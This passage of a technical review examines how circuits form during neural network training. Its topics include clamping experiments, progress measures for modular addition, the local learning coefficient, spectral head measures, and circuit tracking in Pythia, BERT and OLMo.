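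Leaving out almost a third of the tokens could have harmed training for reasons unrelated to copying, so the researchers also trained a control model with the same number of tokens left out at random. At step 5,000, this model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, almost as often as the normal one. The choice of tokens, rather than the number left out, had therefore suppressed copying.

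### When one strategy helps another to develop

A component can also drive the learning of a circuit that doesn't end up using it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar two-layer network on 12,800 kinds of characters whose labels stayed the same throughout training. The network could use an induction circuit to look up a label in the sequence, or it could recall the character's usual label, as long as that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. It learned lookup first but eventually switched to recall.

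When the researchers randomized the labels so that only lookup worked, the network got stuck on a long plateau. They then trained a new network with its second layer fixed at the final weights from the earlier run, after recall had taken over. This network learned lookup quickly.

Those weights might have contained leftovers from the earlier lookup phase. To rule this out, the researchers took second-layer weights from a network trained only on sequences where lookup was useless. Weights taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped a new network learn lookup, but earlier and later ones didn't. Learning to recall labels can therefore build part of what lookup needs, before the second layer becomes too specialized. A rising lookup score would not show that recall, the competing strategy, had helped.

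### What clamping costs

Clamping can make the task easier than in ordinary training. When Singh and colleagues fixed the whole first-layer computation, they gave the second layer the previous and current tokens separately. The ordinary network adds both together in one vector, and the second layer has to learn to read the right one. This simplification could partly explain the sharper drop.

A clamp can also make the network learn a different circuit. When the researchers forced one head to attend only to the wrong label, the loss again fell smoothly, but the network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is learning the circuit it would learn without the clamp.

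Other side effects are harder to see. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) delays grokking by mixing the activations of different training examples. The paper warns that this could also alter the gradients elsewhere in the network and the running averages the optimizer uses to set step sizes, so it calls its evidence "interventional" rather than "causal". The same caution is reasonable for clamping, because it also changes the gradients that reach the rest of the network.

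Progress measures avoid these problems because they don't change training. Researchers can compute a new measure from saved checkpoints alone, without starting another run. This is a large advantage for studying language models, whose developers often don't publish the training data.

Each clamp requires a new training run. Singh and colleagues estimate that one iteration takes about three times as much compute as calculating a progress measure, because it needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. Clamping could still take less compute overall if the isolated part learns much faster than the whole network. In their small model, an ordinary run took about seven minutes on a laptop, and the clamped runs took less time.

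The two methods complement each other, because a progress measure can show which parts are worth clamping. In the variable-lookup model, the "=" token began attending to both operand slots during the same 100 steps in which the second layer learned to match variable tags. To separate these changes, researchers could fix the attention to both slots from the start. If tag matching then improved smoothly and much earlier, the missing attention had probably delayed it. If tag matching still appeared abruptly at about step 5,300, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the addition module or the matching itself.

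## Can formation be tracked without knowing the finished circuit?

Most progress measures depend on knowledge of the finished circuit, including the restricted loss and the seven measures that Exoo and colleagues used.

A measure designed from the finished circuit can miss temporary mechanisms. Minegishi and colleagues saw three circuits appear one after another, and scores based on the third would have stayed low while the model was using the first two. Barez and colleagues describe cases where an ability persists but its mechanism changes, for example when different heads start carrying out the same algorithm. A measure can also be accurate at first and become inaccurate later, as the recall scores of Bietti and colleagues may have done late in training.

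Knowing the finished addition circuit let Nanda and colleagues follow its growth, but they write that they "lack a general notion of criticality" they could have used to predict when the network would generalize.

Finally, the measure depends on the solution a particular run reached. Another run may use different frequencies, so researchers have to identify them again. It may also learn a different algorithm.

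### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two ways of doing it. One is the rotation method, which they call the clock and which has to multiply the sines and cosines of the two numbers. The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

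On a dial with 12 marks, for example, these pairs all add up to 4:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 6 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 11 and 5 | none | 0 |

The midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Doubling the angle turns 2 into 4 and 8 into 16, which is also 4 on this dial. A network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and an MLP can easily compute absolute values.

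The method fails for 11 and 5, which are opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the dial, as it is for every other opposite pair, so it contains no information about the sum. With 59 marks, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce a weak signal. The logits for a candidate answer c show the difference:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

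Using several circles helps because different pairs are opposite each other on each circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

| Measure | What it compares | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | the directions in which changing each number's embedding raises a logit fastest (1 means the same direction) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
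| Distance irrelevance | variation in the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation among all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other number.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched sharply from tending to learn the pizza algorithm to tending to learn the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, so neither description fits the rest.

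The restricted loss could not distinguish the pizza from the clock. Its filter in effect averages over pairs with the same sum, which would replace the pizza's extra factor with its average of about 0.64. The filtered logits would match those of a somewhat weaker clock and would not show the pizza's trouble with opposite pairs.

The pizza network may also have had a temporary mechanism. Its embeddings contained three more circles, suited to the pairs that the main circles handle badly, but on their own these reached only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network formed them early to compensate on those pairs and that weight decay later reduced their role. A measure based on the finished network's most important circles would not track any such change.

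### Are they two algorithms or one?

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two kinds of network learn different algorithms. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons' activation functions. In both networks, the inputs for a group of neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as they would if the network had simply added the two embeddings.

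Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. A neuron that treats both numbers alike responds most when they are equal, and neurons usually did so with either kind of attention. The distributions for the two kinds were very similar, with a statistical distance of 0.02 between them, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 between each of them and the distribution for a network that adds the embeddings by design. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

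*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which shares several authors with that paper, describes both networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one possible answer.

The two sides measured different parts of the network. A shared first step does not explain why the correct logit depends strongly on a − b in one published network and much less in the other. Later weights could start from the same disc and compensate for the weak pairs to different degrees. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two is partly a matter of definition, but the difference affects progress measures, because a measure of the neurons' inputs could treat both networks alike and one based on the pattern in the logits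 could not.

### A measure based only on the embeddings

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing measures record what changes during grokking without explaining why the change should improve test accuracy. They argue that once the network fits its training data, weight decay makes the embeddings more uniform. How much this helps depends on the training set, because every test pair has to be close to a training pair that it can imitate. They propose a measure that needs no Fourier analysis:

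MED = (1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖,

where φ(i) is the embedding of the number i and p is the modulus. MED, short for "main embedding diff", is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. Gu and colleagues report that it changes almost exactly as the test loss does.

It's hard to see why consecutive numbers should move closer together. On a circle with frequency 14, modulo 113, the nearest neighbours are numbers that differ by 8. The distance between consecutive numbers on a circle of radius 1 is 2 sin(πk/p), which gives the following for the key frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues:

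| Frequency k | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between consecutive numbers | 0.76 | 1.65 | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

The average distance between two random points on the circle is 1.27. If the five circles are equally large, the embeddings of consecutive numbers are about 18% further apart than unrelated vectors of the same length. Learning these circles would therefore tend to increase MED. If MED falls in such a network, it is probably because weight decay has shortened all the embeddings. Dividing MED by the average embedding length would show how much of the fall remains.

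The supporting theorem has a related problem because it assumes that φ(i) + φ(j) is close to a fixed vector for each answer. If this held closely for all pairs, the step from φ(i) to φ(i+1) would be nearly the same for every i. But p such steps return to the starting point, so each step would have to be almost zero, and all the numbers would have nearly the same embedding. On the 12-mark dial, φ(1) + φ(3) has a length of 1.73 and φ(11) + φ(5) has a length of 0, although both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. The condition can hold on a circle only with an error about as large as the embeddings, and then it implies very little.

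Gu and colleagues are right that a good explanation should say why a measure tracks generalization. Their own measure still needs one.

### How much the weights can change

A more general approach is to measure how precisely training has fixed the weights. Suppose we change a network's weights slightly in every possible way and keep only the versions whose loss is within ε of the original. Let V(ε) be the volume of this set. The local learning coefficient describes how quickly the volume shrinks when we demand a lower loss:

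λ = −log₂(V(ε/2)/V(ε)), as ε approaches zero.

With only two weights, we can work it out by hand:

| Increase in loss | Effect of halving ε on the volume | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | × 0.50 | 1 |
| w₁² | × 0.71 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | × 0.84 | 1/4 |

In the first row, both weights affect the loss. In the second, w₂ can change freely. In the third, w₁ can also vary more, because small changes to it hardly affect the loss. A lower coefficient means that the network works about equally well with many nearby weight settings, so the solution is simpler in that it requires less precision.

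The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Watanabe developed. In this theory, with n examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 20. Bayesian inference favors the first, simpler solution until there are about 9,100 examples, then favors the second, more accurate one. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches between solutions as the amount of data grows, but it describes Bayesian inference, and its connection to gradient descent remains an analogy.

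Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead run a random walk through the weights near a checkpoint, biased towards low loss and towards the starting point, and estimate the coefficient from the average rise in loss. The estimate requires the training loss, some data and several settings for the random walk, but no knowledge of the circuit. The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one.

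### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout two training runs. One model was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about three million weights. They smoothed the curve, placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention:

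| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | learns which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | starts to use token positions and learns common phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | no major change found |

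To identify the first stage, they compared the model's predictions with how often each token follows another in the data. The mismatch was smallest around the end of LM1. For the second, they set the position vectors to zero and found that this began to harm the model during LM2. They also compared the model's loss on common phrases of three and four tokens with its loss on ordinary text of the same length. For the later stages, they used previous-token, prefix-matching and in-context learning scores.

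During LM2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream, before there was any measurable sign of induction in the outputs or attention patterns. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had the finished circuit.

The second model had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples. Each sequence had its own hidden rule for turning a list of numbers x into a number y, and the model had to infer the rule from the pairs it had seen. Its training also had five stages. The model first ignored the examples and predicted values near zero, the best guess without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and the coefficient fell. Many weights in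 the final normalization layer went to zero in the same period. Changes to many other weights then no longer affected the output, which may explain part of the coefficient's fall. The researchers found no major change in the last stage.

This second case is good evidence that the coefficient is useful, because a researcher who tracked only the ability to learn from examples could easily have stopped looking at step 40,000. The evidence for the exact stage boundaries is weaker. The stages cover the whole run, so every change has to fall into at least one of them, and some changes span several. Previous-token attention rose during both LM3 and LM4, and some first-layer heads had begun to show it in LM2. A better test would be whether changes start or stop near these boundaries more often than near randomly placed ones.

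The coefficient also fell during LM3, and Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why. Similar stages appeared in other runs. Although the paper's title includes the word "drives", the researchers leave the question of cause to future work.

### A separate curve for each head

A coefficient for the whole network can show when something changed but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) adapted it in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The weight-refined version varies only one component's weights, and the data-refined version uses the loss on a particular kind of text.

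They applied both to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape found the same groups that Wang and colleagues had found by studying the heads directly: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that had memorized common token sequences. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have higher coefficients than heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets.

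The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the predictions that worsened most did involve more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened when they removed the other head.

The refined coefficient can show which head is changing and which kind of data matters to it, without anyone choosing an attention pattern in advance, but it doesn't show what the head computes. Wang and colleagues still needed attention patterns and ablations to name the groups of heads. The grouping also used each head's curve over all of training, so it can sort heads only after training ends.

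They cannot guarantee the values are accurate in transformers, but they believe the ranking of heads is right. Barez and colleagues add that the estimates take a lot of compute and that researchers have demonstrated the method only on toy models.

### When two heads divide the work

Some changes are visible in a quantity that is much easier to compute. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two attention heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. To continue the sorted list, a head has to attend to the smallest number that is larger than the current one and copy it.

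They tracked the local learning coefficient together with the circuit rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output, and the circuit rank is the sum of the ranks of all the QK and OV circuits. Each of the four circuits started with a rank of 48, for a total of 192. The run had three stages:

| Stage | Loss | Local learning coefficient | Circuit rank |
|---|---|---|---|
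| The model learns to sort | falls steeply | rises | constant |
| Both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers | flat | flat | constant |
| Each head copies its own ranges | falls further | falls | falls |

A head that copies fewer numbers needs fewer independent directions, which probably explains the lower rank. The heads also divided the numbers between them even when the model was trained without weight decay, so the pressure towards simpler solutions does not come only from an explicit penalty on large weights.

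The circuit rank can be computed from the weights alone, but it stayed constant while the model learned the task. A matrix can change completely while its rank stays the same, so the rank is useful for detecting this kind of simplification but poor at detecting the formation of a circuit. It also doesn't show how the numbers are divided among the heads, which Urdshals and Urdshals saw by plotting the OV circuits.

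The final arrangement of the heads depended on the data. With uniformly random lists, where neighbouring numbers differed by 4.7 on average, the heads divided the work until the end of training. With lists whose average gap was 2.2, one head gradually stopped handling its share and began to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. The rank alone could not have distinguished these two forms of specialization.

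### Four heads out of 128

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) looks for heads whose output starts to depend on the content of the input. The test model has 51 million weights and eight layers of 16 heads each. It was trained on children's stories mixed with passages that mention a secret code and later prompt for it.

At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 such passages and recorded each head's output at the position where the model has to give the code. This produces a table with one row per passage. Its singular values σᵢ show how much the outputs vary along different directions, and the participation ratio turns them into an effective number of directions:

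PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σ σⱼ².

If the head's output always points in the same direction, PR is 1. If it is spread equally over 20 directions, PR is 20.

In one run, four first-layer heads stood out. Their ratios rose from about 2 at step 400 to more than 20 by step 800 or soon after. The next head's ratio varied by only 12 over the period, and no other head's varied by 10. An ablation at step 4,000 confirmed that the four mattered:

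| Heads removed | Accuracy on the secret code |
|---|---|
| none | 84% |
| the four selected heads | 15% |
| four other first-layer heads | 85% |
| the most important of the four alone | 60% |

The selected heads also gave 14% to 27% of their attention to the code's first appearance, compared with at most 6% for the other first-layer heads. The selected heads' outputs had become varied because the codes differed between passages.

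Xu found these heads without labels, attention patterns or ablations, but the method still relied on knowledge of the task. It used the position where the model answers and looked for large changes between steps 200 and 1,000, when the model was known to learn the task. The ratio doesn't show what a head has begun to respond to. In some larger models, the highest-ranked heads responded to content in general, so Xu had to add a search for specific attention patterns.

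The method can also miss important heads. In a second run, it selected four heads in the last two layers, and removing them reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing instead the four first-layer heads that were on the first run's list reduced accuracy to 25%, although their ratios had not stood out. The measure would miss a head whose output becomes useful without becoming more varied.

### Could any of these measures predict a transition?

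Recognizing a change as it happens is easier than predicting it. Under the definition Gu and colleagues use, a progress measure only has to distinguish when a phenomenon occurs from when it doesn't. Test accuracy itself meets that definition for grokking. A prediction has to come early enough to be useful, and the rule behind it has to be chosen before the outcome is known.

The stage boundaries of Hoogland and colleagues don't meet this standard, because a plateau in the coefficient is recognizable as a boundary only after the curve has left it. Smoothing the curve also uses both earlier and later points.

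The evidence for the spectral method is also limited. In Pythia 1B, a public language model, Xu followed three heads and found that the ratio was elevated "at or before" the checkpoint where each head's attention pattern appeared. If the ratio rose only at that checkpoint, it gave no advance warning. In the smaller model, the ratios were high by step 800, but the paper gives the accuracy at that step as 50% in one place and 98% in another, so it is unclear how long before the accuracy the ratios rose.

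Even a reliable early sign of circuit formation may not be enough to predict when a model will generalize. The later phases of grokking began at different times in different runs by Nanda and colleagues, so someone who noticed the circuit starting to form would have known that generalization was likely, but not when.

To test a forecast, researchers could choose a measure and a threshold using some training runs, then apply them to new runs during training. The new runs should include some that never make the transition, such as grokking experiments without weight decay. Otherwise, a measure that rises in every run would appear to predict the transition perfectly.

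## Do the measures carry over to language models?

Progress measures work well on small models trained on one task, because researchers can work out the finished circuit and save as many checkpoints as they like. Neither is usually possible with language models, but researchers have still used attention scores, ablations and probes to follow several circuits in these models through training.

### What changes outside toy tasks

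In the variable-lookup model, we know that the final MLP should receive the two numbers to be added. But nobody can write down the ideal input for the part of a language model that predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers instead substitute activations from a similar sentence, such as "The key to the cabinet", and check whether the prediction changes to "is".

A language model also learns many abilities at once. One head may take part in several of them, and several heads may do the same job. Removing a head can therefore have no visible effect, or harm an ability that the researchers weren't studying.

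Sudden improvements are also hard to see in the overall loss. Suppose a new circuit raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 90%, but only for one token in 1,000. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.002. Induction heads are an exception, because they help predict so many tokens that the loss curve has a visible bump when they form.

Most researchers can't afford to repeat a large training run, so they depend on published checkpoints. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes the Pythia models as rare because they are open, come in several sizes and have checkpoints from early in training. Each has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Other families have larger gaps. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), Olmo 3 has no checkpoint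 between steps 0 and 1,000, and SmolLM3 has one only every 40,000 steps. Even in Pythia, a 100-step jump like the one in the variable-lookup model could fall entirely between two checkpoints.

### Attention to grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, avoided this problem by training their own copies of BERT, a 12-layer model that learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. They measured how closely its attention follows grammar. In "builds ugly nests", for example, "ugly" modifies "nests", so "nests" is the parent of "ugly". They computed the score in three steps:

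1. For each word i, each head's guess at the parent is the word j with the largest value of max(A(i, j), A(j, i)), the stronger of the attention weights in the two directions.
2. For each type of grammatical relation, such as adjective and noun, they keep the head that guesses best.
3. The score is the share of words whose parent the chosen head identifies correctly.

To measure grammatical ability, they used pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and counted how often the model found the correct one more probable. They dated each change by finding the step t with the largest value of

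[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. This is where the curve bends upward most sharply. The formula always returns some step, even for a curve without a real jump, but here the jumps were also visible in the plots.

The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammatical accuracy began to rise later, while the loss was still falling. The order was the same in all three runs, and both jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures. Two separate changes therefore took place during a single drop in the loss.

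Among 25 finished BERT models, however, the attention score did not predict either the loss or grammatical accuracy. The models all had an accuracy of about 83% or 84%, so there was little variation to predict. For stronger evidence, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. The third column is an average score on language-understanding tasks after further training on each task:

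| Attention to related words | Loss | Language understanding | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the attention structure made the model worse at grammar, which supports the idea that the structure helps the model learn it. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary, but the suppressed model still chose the right sentence 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The penalty used to suppress the structure also discourages heads from moving information between related words for any purpose, so some of the harm may have other causes. Encouraging the structure did not improve grammar and made the model worse overall, so a higher attention score does not always mean a better model.

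Brief suppression, lasting 3,000 steps, helped slightly, perhaps because it gave a competing strategy time to develop. But this was the best of several durations the researchers tried, and its advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Ending the suppression at around step 6,000, while the model was learning the competing strategy, produced the worst models. After much longer suppression, the attention score never jumped.

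### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

- Names: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".
- Pronouns: "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he".
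- Years: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32.
- Verbs: "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are".

At each of the 154 checkpoints, they paired every input with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. For the names task, the corrupted sentence has Mary giving the drink. For each connection in the model, they used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if that connection carried its value from the corrupted input. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried corrupted values. Circuits found before the model has learned the task mean little, because there is hardly any performance to preserve.

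Pythia models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are responsible for the new abilities. But Pythia has only about four checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens, so the evidence that the heads appeared before the abilities is weak.

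The heads later changed, but performance on the tasks stayed about the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series (such as "12" after "11"), weakened near the end of training as another head took over.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they worked out the finished circuit for the names task. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and the last group copies Mary or lowers the logit of John. For each step, they calculated

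share = effect of disrupting the expected heads / effect of disrupting everything that could contribute to that step.

The shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. They were above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that the final algorithm was in use early on. It doesn't rule out a temporary second mechanism, because the researchers looked only for the kinds of heads they had found in the finished circuit. They also ran this test on only one task and one family of models.

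### Subject–verb agreement in eleven training runs

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied agreement between subject and verb in more detail. They tracked individual neurons as well as heads, in Pythia 1B and in ten training runs of Pythia 410M. Their basic measure is the agreement gap, the average of

ln(probability of the correct verb / probability of the other verb).

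They test a component in two ways. For necessity, they use mean ablation and calculate the share of the gap that disappears. For sufficiency, they replace its activations with those from the same sentence with a singular subject made plural, or the reverse:

sufficiency = (gap − gap after the swap) / (gap − gap on the other sentence).

The fully trained Pythia 1B has a gap of 3.48 on one sentence and −3.48 on the other. Mean ablation of a small circuit, with 18 neurons and one attention head, leaves a gap of 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78%. Swapping its activations gives a gap of −2.29, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. Sufficiency has a weaker meaning here than in the grokking experiments because the rest of the model keeps running. The swap shows that the circuit can change the answer, but not that it could produce the answer alone.

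The models learned agreement early. Accuracy was below 2% at step 512, but by step 2,000 it was 99% in Pythia 1B and had a median of 97% in the smaller models. The circuit kept changing long after that. The table gives the number of neurons at the subject's position needed for 50% necessity and sufficiency in Pythia 1B, and the lower of the two scores for each of three heads:

| Step | Neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
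|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

A researcher who studied only the finished model would choose the head in layer 13 and trace its score back through the checkpoints. The score would suggest that the circuit formed around step 18,000, although the model had learned the task 16,000 steps earlier.

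The neurons changed less than the heads. Of the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000, 18 were among the 31 needed at the end. Many of them first affected the verb through the head in layer 15 and later through the one in layer 13.

Two of the ten runs of Pythia 410M had sudden spikes in the loss. In the other eight, the number of neurons needed for agreement fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs. In one of the runs with a spike, none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this replacement, because the model still did well on agreement after the spike.

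The exact counts are less certain than the trend. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate and counted from the top of the list, so the early counts will be too high if the ranking is less accurate early in training. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the count for Pythia 1B rose again at the end of training, probably because the finished circuit relies more on neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb.

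### Heads that leave the pattern but stay in the circuit

Induction circuits change in a similar way. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked them in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only part of its network. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct position at least 50 times as much attention as it gave a typical other position.

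The set of heads that first passed this test and the set that passed at the end shared only about a third of their combined members. In OLMo the difference came entirely from heads that joined later, while in the other two models some early heads also dropped out. Each circuit had only a few heads, so one head crossing the cut-off changes the overlap considerably, but it stayed between 20% and 50% for cut-offs from 30 to 100.

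Xu tested whether the heads that dropped out still mattered by removing them. In Pythia, this lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10 percentage points when the circuit had just formed, but had no clear effect at the end of training. These heads had become attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text.

The induction score of one head in OLMoE fell from 156 to 1, yet removing the head still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, far more than removing random heads from the same layer. The head had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which other heads can use to find what came next. It would seem to have left the circuit if judged by its prefix-matching score, but it had only taken on an earlier step. The drop was large relative to the model's accuracy on this test, which was only about 4% to 5%, but the samples of control heads were small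 and gave noisy results. Xu had one training run per model and saw this change of role only in OLMoE.

The same paper offers better evidence that the participation ratio, the spectral measure from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, can give an early signal. For the main induction head in Pythia 1B, the ratio had jumped from 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, but the attention score did not pass the cut-off until 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead. However, this comparison had no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and a separate test in the paper found a head with an induction score of 125 at 2.1 billion. If that was the same head, the lead was about fourfold.

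Heads can also change from induction to a more general function during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shared by the examples in a prompt. To measure a head's function-vector score, the researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, insert the head's average output from correct prompts, and measure how much this helps the model give the right answer. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but the researchers never saw the reverse.

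In fully trained models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt learning from examples in the prompt only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it much more. A model's induction score can therefore fall while a more useful mechanism develops.

### Probes that reach their ceiling early

Linear probes have a different problem in language models, because many succeed within the first few thousand steps. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on OLMo-2 1B at every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The four datasets consisted of pairs of similar sentences:

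| Difference within each pair | Example | Probe first reaches 70% | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | step 1,000 | 86% |
| A positive or negative word | "excellent" or "terrible" | step 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | step 5,000 | 63% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | "handed the finished" or "handed finished the" | step 6,000 | 59% |

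The order in which the probes succeed on the four datasets matches the order of the accuracies in the last column, which are for a simple classifier that only sees which words are present. The probes may succeed earlier on some datasets just because the answer can be predicted from the words alone, so this may not be the order in which the model acquires the four abilities. The evidence that the model uses context is better for the third dataset. In the finished model, a probe trained on three kinds of sentence was 85% accurate on a fourth kind, compared with 60% for the word-based classifier.

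The first probe's accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and hardly changed after that. To detect further changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest tested amount that brought the probe's accuracy below 60%. A representation is fragile if this amount, called the critical noise, is low.

Suppose one layer places the two kinds of sentence at +1 and −1 along the probe's direction, and another places them at +3 and −3. Without noise, both probes are 100% accurate. With noise of standard deviation 1, the first probe misclassifies 16% of the sentences and the second 0.1%.

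Most of the change in fragility that looked like continued learning was a change in the size of the activations. Before rescaling, average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, it barely changed over the same period (13.8 to 15.0). Late layers had tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbed them less. After rescaling, they tolerated only about twice as much.

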